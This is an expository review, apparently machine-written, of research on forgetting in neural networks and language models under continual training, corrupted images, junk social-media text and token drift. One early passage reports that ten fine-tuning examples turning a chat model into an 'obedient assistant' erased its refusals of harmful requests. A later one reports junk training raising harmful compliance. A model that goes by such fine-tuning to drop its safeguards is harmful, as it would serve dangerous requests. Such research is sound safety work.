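Language models provide striking evidence of hidden knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

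Zheng and colleagues next took copies of the model from various points in this training and trained each one for a single pass through half of the old questions. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end. The retraining questions contained no information about the birthdays and employers in the test, so the model must have kept those facts. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of loss spurious forgetting and attribute it to a decline in "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task.

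A few examples can be enough to restore a lost behavior. A safety-trained chat model stopped refusing harmful requests after training on ten examples that changed its identity to an obedient assistant. Training it on ten example refusals, none from its original safety training, raised its safety score from 0% to about 99%.

This test is less conclusive for images than for facts such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from one another. Training on a few clean images of dogs teaches a network something about others. If brief training on clean images restores accuracy, the network may have recovered old knowledge or learned quickly from the new examples. Giving the same training to a network that has seen only corrupted data would help to distinguish these explanations.

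### A collapse that reverses during training on new data

Hidden knowledge can even return without training on any old examples. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from separate halves of the vocabulary. They then trained it on facts about new people, with all the answers drawn from B's half. Recall of the A facts collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined.

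They reproduced this in a minimal model that stores each fact as a link between a key (the subject) and an answer:

key_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is common to all keys, e_i is random and belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The model turns a key into a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and converts it into a probability for each answer. Forgetting then develops in four steps:

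1. All the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, so the early errors push in a common direction. Because the keys overlap, the old facts' hidden states move with them, at a speed proportional to α.
2. This common shift favours answers from the new half. The A facts lose to them, although their positions relative to one another barely change.
3. Rescaling keeps the total length fixed, so the shift crowds out the part of each state that identifies its fact. This helps at first, while the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned them, the shift gets in the way, and training reverses it. The A facts then reappear.
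4. Small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, and nothing reverses them. They cause the slow, lasting decline.

At the lowest point, the transformer recalled 12% of the A facts, but it still ranked the right answer first within the correct half of the vocabulary for 86% of the A facts. Subtracting the average change in the outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. The theory explains the timing, since the shift reverses only when the model has learned enough about the new facts. It doesn't explain the depth, because it assumes infinitely small steps, where the learning rate changes only the speed of training. Even so, the experiment suggests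 that some of the extra forgetting at high learning rates is temporary.

Lost facts do not always return. In a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters, old facts partly returned when the new facts were about invented people, whose names gave no clue to the answers, but never returned when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues think the old facts stayed lost in the second case because the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, which keeps the common shift useful. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases.

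All these data are new facts rather than corrupted inputs, which affects the mechanism. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from the whole vocabulary, the collapse disappeared and only gradual forgetting remained. Corrupting images normally leaves the categories and their proportions unchanged, so the minimal model predicts no collapse of this kind for them. The labels also stay the same when digits are rotated, so the stability gap seen there must have another cause.

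### Corrupted data first, clean data afterwards

Some of the best evidence on whether training on corrupted images does lasting harm comes from experiments that reverse the order and start with the corrupted images. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, took their idea from infant cataracts, which can permanently impair sight if removed too late. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, then on clean images for 160 epochs, or passes through the data.

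If Achille and colleagues did not remove the blur from the training images within the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended with up to three times the error of one trained only on clean images. Its first layer had learned only smooth filters, which respond to coarse patterns, and it failed to develop filters for fine detail later. They call this early phase a critical learning period. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels had almost no lasting effect. Replacing the images with noise did less harm than blurring them. Their explanation is that the network learns from blurred images that photographs have no fine structure, but learns nothing about photographs from noise.

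Deeper networks were more sensitive to blurred images early in training. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods even in networks that only multiply and add, and attributes them to the networks' depth and the structure of the data.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which Achille and colleagues had also tested. He imitated their blur by extending the benchmark's pixelation scale from level 5 to level 9. The lasting loss appeared again, but it nearly vanished when he reset the learning rate to its starting value as he switched to clean images. Resetting to higher learning rates generally gave better results.

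The learning rate in these experiments fell by 3% per epoch, so after 140 blurred epochs it was only about 1.4% of its starting value. Much of the damage may therefore have seemed permanent only because the remaining training steps were too small to repair it. Achille and colleagues had argued against this explanation because they also found a critical period with a fixed learning rate. But their fixed rate for CIFAR-10 was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, so the steps in that test were small throughout.

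Pawlak also compared types of corruption, including some beyond the 15 in the main benchmark, at severity level 5 without the reset.

| Lasting loss of clean accuracy | Types of corruption |
|---|---|
| Mild: none measurable | brightness, saturation, spatter |
| Medium: less than 2 points | Gaussian blur, defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, fog, frost, snow, impulse noise |
| Strong: more than 2 points | pixelation, elastic distortion, speckle noise, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, frosted glass |

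He then varied the severity of pixelation, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise. Higher severity increased the loss for all three, but it also changed which did the most harm. After 140 corrupted epochs, Gaussian noise was the most harmful at level 5 and the least harmful at level 9. Pawlak attributes this to noise mainly restricting learning to fine detail, while blur and pixelation remove both fine and medium detail. This is doubtful, because photographs have little energy in their fine detail, so noise spread evenly across spatial frequencies obscures it first. The ranking may also reflect the severity scales, which aren't matched across corruptions.

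Another of Pawlak's arguments may explain the change better. He expects the harm to shrink once a corruption removes all information about the categories, as with the pure noise Achille and colleagues used. Extreme Gaussian noise may come closer to this point than extreme blur, which leaves rough shapes and colours. If he is right, the lasting loss should peak before the corruption reaches its maximum strength, but he did not test corruptions strong enough to find out.

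A shortage of data did more harm than any of these corruptions. Networks that first trained on only 2% of the clean images, about 1,000 photographs, ended with a much larger gap, though resetting the learning rate closed it completely. When only some categories started out corrupted, the network later confused clean images from those categories with images from the others, and Pawlak reports that changing the learning rate helped less.

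### What the reverse order can show

These experiments measure how well a network can learn from clean images after a period of corrupted ones. They help predict what happens when someone repairs a faulty scanner and training resumes on good scans. They don't measure forgetting, because the network had no skill with clean images to lose. A type of corruption that leaves no lasting loss in Pawlak's table could still cause a large temporary drop in a network first trained on clean images.

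One experiment by Achille and colleagues comes closer to the switch from clean to corrupted data. They trained a network on clean images, blurred the images for 40 epochs, and then returned to clean ones. The blur reduced final accuracy most when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. It had little or no lasting effect when it began after accuracy had levelled off. This suggests that a well-trained network can usually regain its accuracy if clean data return.

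The network may have forgotten a great deal during the late blur and learned it again afterwards. Achille and colleagues report the final accuracy, not the accuracy at the end of the blurred period or the number of steps needed to recover, so their result doesn't show that the knowledge was merely hidden. The learning rate had also fallen to about 5% of its starting value by epoch 100, which limited how far the late blurred images could move the weights.

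The timing of a learning-rate reset matters because large steps add to the damage when training switches to corrupted images but help the network recover once clean images return.

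## Measuring the drop in language models trained further on different or low-quality text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers often continue this training on a new source, such as legal documents, a practice called continual pretraining. To measure what the model has lost, they can test it on held-out text from the original source before and after. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct next token, averaged over the text and counted in units called nats. Lower is better, so the subtraction runs the other way from accuracy:

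rise in loss = L_after − L_before

A rise of 0.1 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by about 10%.

Loss is sensitive to small changes but doesn't show which tasks the model can still do, so researchers also use benchmarks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) averages the drop in accuracy across the tasks the model was not being trained on. Benchmark scores also depend on how well a model follows the question format. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* points out that instruction training can raise scores by making existing knowledge easier to bring out. In spurious forgetting, scores fall because knowledge the model still has becomes harder to bring out.

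A new source of text changes the labels as well as the inputs, because each label is the next token, whereas corrupting an image changes only the input. For example, a legal opinion and a tennis report continue differently after the words "the court". One model can in principle learn both, because the earlier words usually show which kind of text it is.

### A law for the loss after the switch

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, trained models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They then switched to Knowledge-Pile, a collection of specialised web text, or to Pile-of-Law, which is legal text. One formula describes the loss at every step:

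L = L_0 + A(S_pre + S)^(−α) − C_1 D_pre − C_2 D + B(1 − (1 + E S)^(−β))

S_pre is the sum of the learning rates of all steps before the switch, and S is the sum for all steps since. D_pre and D measure how far the learning rate has fallen before and after the switch, respectively. Both give recent reductions less weight because their effect takes time to build up. The other letters are constants fitted to the measured losses.

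Everything before the B term describes a hidden curve, the loss the model would have had if it had never switched. This curve serves as an unshifted control without the extra training run. L_0 is a floor, and the A term shrinks as training accumulates. The D terms lower the loss because smaller learning-rate steps let the weights settle. If the learning rate goes back up at the switch, D turns negative, which raises the loss even without a change in data. The hidden curve isn't fully separate from the effect of the new data, because Wang and colleagues allow C_2 to differ from C_1 to reflect that data.

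The B term represents the effect of the new text. At the switch, S is zero, so the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. As S grows, (1 + E S)^(−β) shrinks toward zero and the term levels off at B. The table shows this change for a learning rate of 0.0002, with E = 100, which is close to one of the fitted values, and β = 0.5, which is only illustrative.

| Steps since the switch | S | Share of B reached |
|---|---|---|
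| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 29% |
| 500 | 0.1 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 10 | 97% |

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach each row but leaves B unchanged. Similarly, a small learning rate only delayed the damage in the one-weight model of noisy inputs.

The term rises linearly at first, whereas the loss expansion predicts a flat start for a fully converged network. The two are compatible if the language model was still improving when the data changed, because a control would then keep improving on the original text and the switched model would start to fall behind it at the first step.

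The formula fits the losses closely, with an R² (the share of their variation that it accounts for) of 0.9944 on the original text and 0.9993 on the new text. These values are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, because much of the variation is probably the smooth fall in loss during training, which many curves could fit. The shift term has better support, because models that switched at different points had nearly the same shift curve, and so did models of three different sizes. The fitted formula also predicted losses under learning-rate schedules that Wang and colleagues had not used for fitting.

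The shift grew with the distance between the two sources. Legal text raised the loss on web pages more sharply than Knowledge-Pile did, and a mixture of 67% FineWeb and 33% Knowledge-Pile caused the smallest shift. The fitted law doesn't calculate this distance from the texts themselves, so a developer has to run some training on the new source, fit B, E and β, and then extrapolate.

In the fit for Knowledge-Pile, B is 0.276, and replay multiplies the shift term by 1 − e^(−3.238r), where r is the share of new text in the training data. The term levels off at about 0.27 nats without replay, 0.22 nats if half the training text is original, and 0.08 nats if 90% is.

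The total loss on old text doesn't have to keep rising, because the hidden curve continues to fall. Wang and colleagues expect the switched model's loss to eventually approach that of a model trained only on the new text. If the original model already did better on old text than such a model would, training on more new text can't restore its performance. If the original model was poorly trained, or the sources are similar, the loss may rise and later fall below its starting point. Taken literally, the law implies that the benefit of the original training eventually disappears completely, but this extrapolates from runs of limited length.

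### Junk posts and their controls

Legal text is different from web text but not worse. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested low-quality text instead. They started from one million public posts on Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways:

| | Junk | Control |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement | under 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes | over 100 tokens, with none of these |
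| By content | posts that the model GPT-4o-mini classed as sensational, misleading or superficial | posts it classed as accurate, thoughtful or educational |

Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels 76% of the time. Each junk set and each control set had 1.22 million tokens, and the researchers mixed them in five proportions. They trained four chat models on the mixtures with the same settings: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B (B means billion parameters). They then briefly instruction-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, and did the same to the original models to make the comparison fair.

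These are Llama 3 8B's scores on school science questions, which it answered with written reasoning, and on finding information in long texts:

| Share of junk | Science, by engagement | Long texts, by engagement | Science, by content | Long texts, by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
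| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Scores fell as the share of junk chosen by engagement rose, but junk chosen by content had almost no effect until it had replaced all the control posts. On the science questions, the model trained on engagement junk scored 20.0 points lower than the original model but 14.9 points lower than the model trained on control posts, because training on the control posts also lowered the score. A score for compliance with harmful requests rose from 61.4 in the original model to 68.0 after training on the control posts and 88.8 after training on the junk.

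Llama's score fell the most on the science questions. Compared with their controls, Qwen2.5 7B lost 4.5 points, Qwen2.5 0.5B lost 6.7 and Qwen3 4B lost 3.9. The loss for Qwen2.5 0.5B is more serious than it looks, because its control scored only 38.1%. If guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, training on the junk text removed about half of that model's margin above chance, compared with about a third of Llama's.

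Much of Llama's drop seems to occur because the model stopped writing out its reasoning. When answering the harder science questions without written reasoning, the junk-trained model scored only 4.6 points below the control. When Xing and colleagues asked for reasoning, three quarters of its failures contained none. Many of the training posts were a single short remark, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to answer in the same way.

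Later training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction tuning to 50,000 examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but the best repaired models were still 17.3 points behind the original on the science questions and 9 points behind on long texts. Further pretraining on ordinary web pages or on control posts helped less. The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the damage is deeply internalised, because they deliberately chose general-purpose data for the repair. Training briefly on worked answers to other science questions would test better for spurious forgetting, because it could restore the habit of reasoning.

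### Whether the controls isolate text quality

The engagement comparison changes length and popularity together, and takes both from the extremes. Only about 1% of posts are long enough for the control. Xing and colleagues therefore added two other controls, trained in the same way with the same number of tokens:

| Training text for Llama 3 8B | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, ignored posts (the main control) | 72.1 | 89.7 |
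| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on ordinary web pages from C4, a cleaned collection, lowered the science score by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20.0 points lost with junk. Measured against this control, the junk effect is 9.4 points rather than 14.9. Performance on long texts fell little after training on the web pages but a lot after training on random posts, which suggests that short training texts cause much of that drop.

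When the junk and control posts differed only in length, the gap was 10.0 points on the science questions and 16.9 on long texts. When they differed only in popularity, the gaps were 16.6 and 13.7. The model never saw the number of likes, so the popularity gaps must come from differences in the text of the posts. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative in tone than the control posts, for example, but the experiment can't show whether this contributed to the gaps.

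The learning rate had an even larger effect. At ten times the standard rate, the control model scored 40.3 on long texts and the junk model scored 11.6. At a tenth of the standard rate, they scored 91.9 and 87.6. Training on the better posts at the high rate therefore did far more harm than training on junk at the low rate.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training posts affects how much performance a model loses, even when the amount of text is held equal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of quality. The content-based version comes closer, though its effect was smaller and appeared only at 100% junk. A cleaner test would copy the image experiments by rewriting good documents at several levels of sloppiness or sensationalism while keeping their length, topic and facts the same.

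### Divergence on the new task

Both the law and the junk experiment describe shift strength by the training data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked instead at how far the model's own answers had moved. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D = average over inputs x of Σ p_old(y|x) × log(p_old(y|x) / p_new(y|x))

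The sum runs over the possible answers y, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities the model gives them before and after further training. If the old model gave two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the new one gives them 50% each, the divergence for that input is about 0.19. The inputs come from the new task, so the measurement needs no old data.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then continued with the digits alone. The task was to tell odd from even, and any even digit was an acceptable answer for an even one, so networks could solve it perfectly with very different answers. The researchers ran about 500 versions of each training method and compared the loss of accuracy on clothing with several possible predictors:

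| Predictor | R² of a quadratic fit |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old to new (the formula above) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new to old | 0.93 |
| Change in internal features | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, unweighted sum | 0.34 |

With a language model of 3 billion parameters, the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

The poor result for weight changes fits the loss expansion, in which the change in loss depends on direction and curvature as well as distance. The importance weighting should partly correct for this, but it is also an approximation for small changes.

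In the experiment, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, caused less forgetting than supervised training on answers from elsewhere, and it changed the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which fully correct labels were closest to the original network's answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that the choice of target answers matters more than the training method.

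Later results are mixed. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) fine-tuned one language model on 23 mathematics datasets of equal size and found that forgetting closely followed the new-to-old divergence, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.85. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link on one dataset, but on another, more divergence often went with less forgetting. Each of its correlations was calculated from only six models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that divergence in the outputs doesn't fully explain forgetting, and finds that supervised training disrupts more of a model's internal circuits than reinforcement learning does.

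For corrupted images, the measure could mislead when comparing different strengths of corruption. A network that performed very poorly on heavily noisy images has to change its outputs on them a great deal to improve, so the divergence will be large even if its outputs on clean images stay the same. The measure is probably more useful for comparing several ways of training on the same corrupted images.

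Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show how a behaviour can vanish without being damaged. In their model, a fraction β of the outputs follows an old behaviour and the rest follows a new one. If the two never produce the same output, supervised training on new examples alone gives a loss of

log(1 / (1 − β)) + a term that doesn't depend on β

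This is lowest at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour even if the model still represents it perfectly. If a share λ of the training examples is old, the best β is λ. The model has no prompt to indicate which behaviour to use, so it exaggerates the problem for a chat model, but it is consistent with Llama no longer writing out its reasoning after training on short posts.

### Tokens missing from the new text

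Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace a large part of the forgetting in some language models to one place. A model holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. To score a token, it multiplies this list by its internal summary of the text so far, h, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient for the embedding of token t is

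(p_t − 1) h if t is the correct next token

p_t h if it isn't

where p_t is the probability the model gave it. A token that never occurs in the new text is never correct, so every step pushes its score down. The push is tiny, but always in much the same direction, and Adam enlarges it by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant ε. If a gradient stays at 0.0000001 and ε has its usual value of 0.00000001, the weight still moves by 91% of the full learning rate.

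Han and colleagues tested this by continuing to train English-based models on 40 million tokens of Korean. In five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they froze the output embedding weights with the smallest gradients. Most of these weights belonged to tokens that were rare or absent in the Korean text. Freezing them prevented 31% to 51% of the rise in loss on English and code, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing weights with equally small gradients in the body of the network made almost no difference.

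They also propose a distance between corpora that needs no training. Vocabulary deficiency is the share of positions in the old text whose correct next token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, it ranked three new sources correctly:

| New text | Vocabulary deficiency | Rise in loss on other kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.04 nats |
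| Code | 55.9% | 0.08 nats |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.66 nats |

The ranking was also correct for two other models, but this is a small test, with three sources per model. The measure ranks the sources by damage but doesn't show the size of the damage, since an increase from 56% to 63% came with an eightfold rise. It also depends on the amount of text, because few tokens appear 1,000 times in a small sample of any source.

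Replay reduced forgetting far more in these experiments than in Wang and colleagues' fit. Adding 1% of original text reduced forgetting by 28% in one model and 38% in another, whereas the fitted formula for Knowledge-Pile implies a reduction of about 0.1%. A little English may have a large effect when the new text is Korean, because some tokens missing from the Korean text become correct predictions again.

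Model size also mattered more here. At the same learning rate and with the same amount of Korean, the loss rose by 0.66 nats in Pythia-410M and by 0.47 in a model more than three times as large. Wang and colleagues had found that size had almost no effect on the shift, but they measured it against the hidden curve and used different text. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

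Missing tokens are unlikely to explain the harm from junk posts, because the posts are in English. When Han and colleagues used ordinary English instructions as the new text, freezing the output embeddings prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in two of three models. The mechanism shouldn't matter much for corrupted images either, as long as every category still appears in training. It could matter for collections such as ImageNet-A, which lack most of ImageNet's categories.

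Raising ε to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone shrinks the step in the example above from 91% to 0.1% of the learning rate. This prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models of up to 12 billion parameters, but attempts to undo the drift after training recovered less than 5%. Han and colleagues found that other changes to the same embeddings compensated for the drift, so removing it left those changes with nothing to offset. Resetting part of a network after training can therefore fail to repair damage that freezing the same part during training would have prevented.
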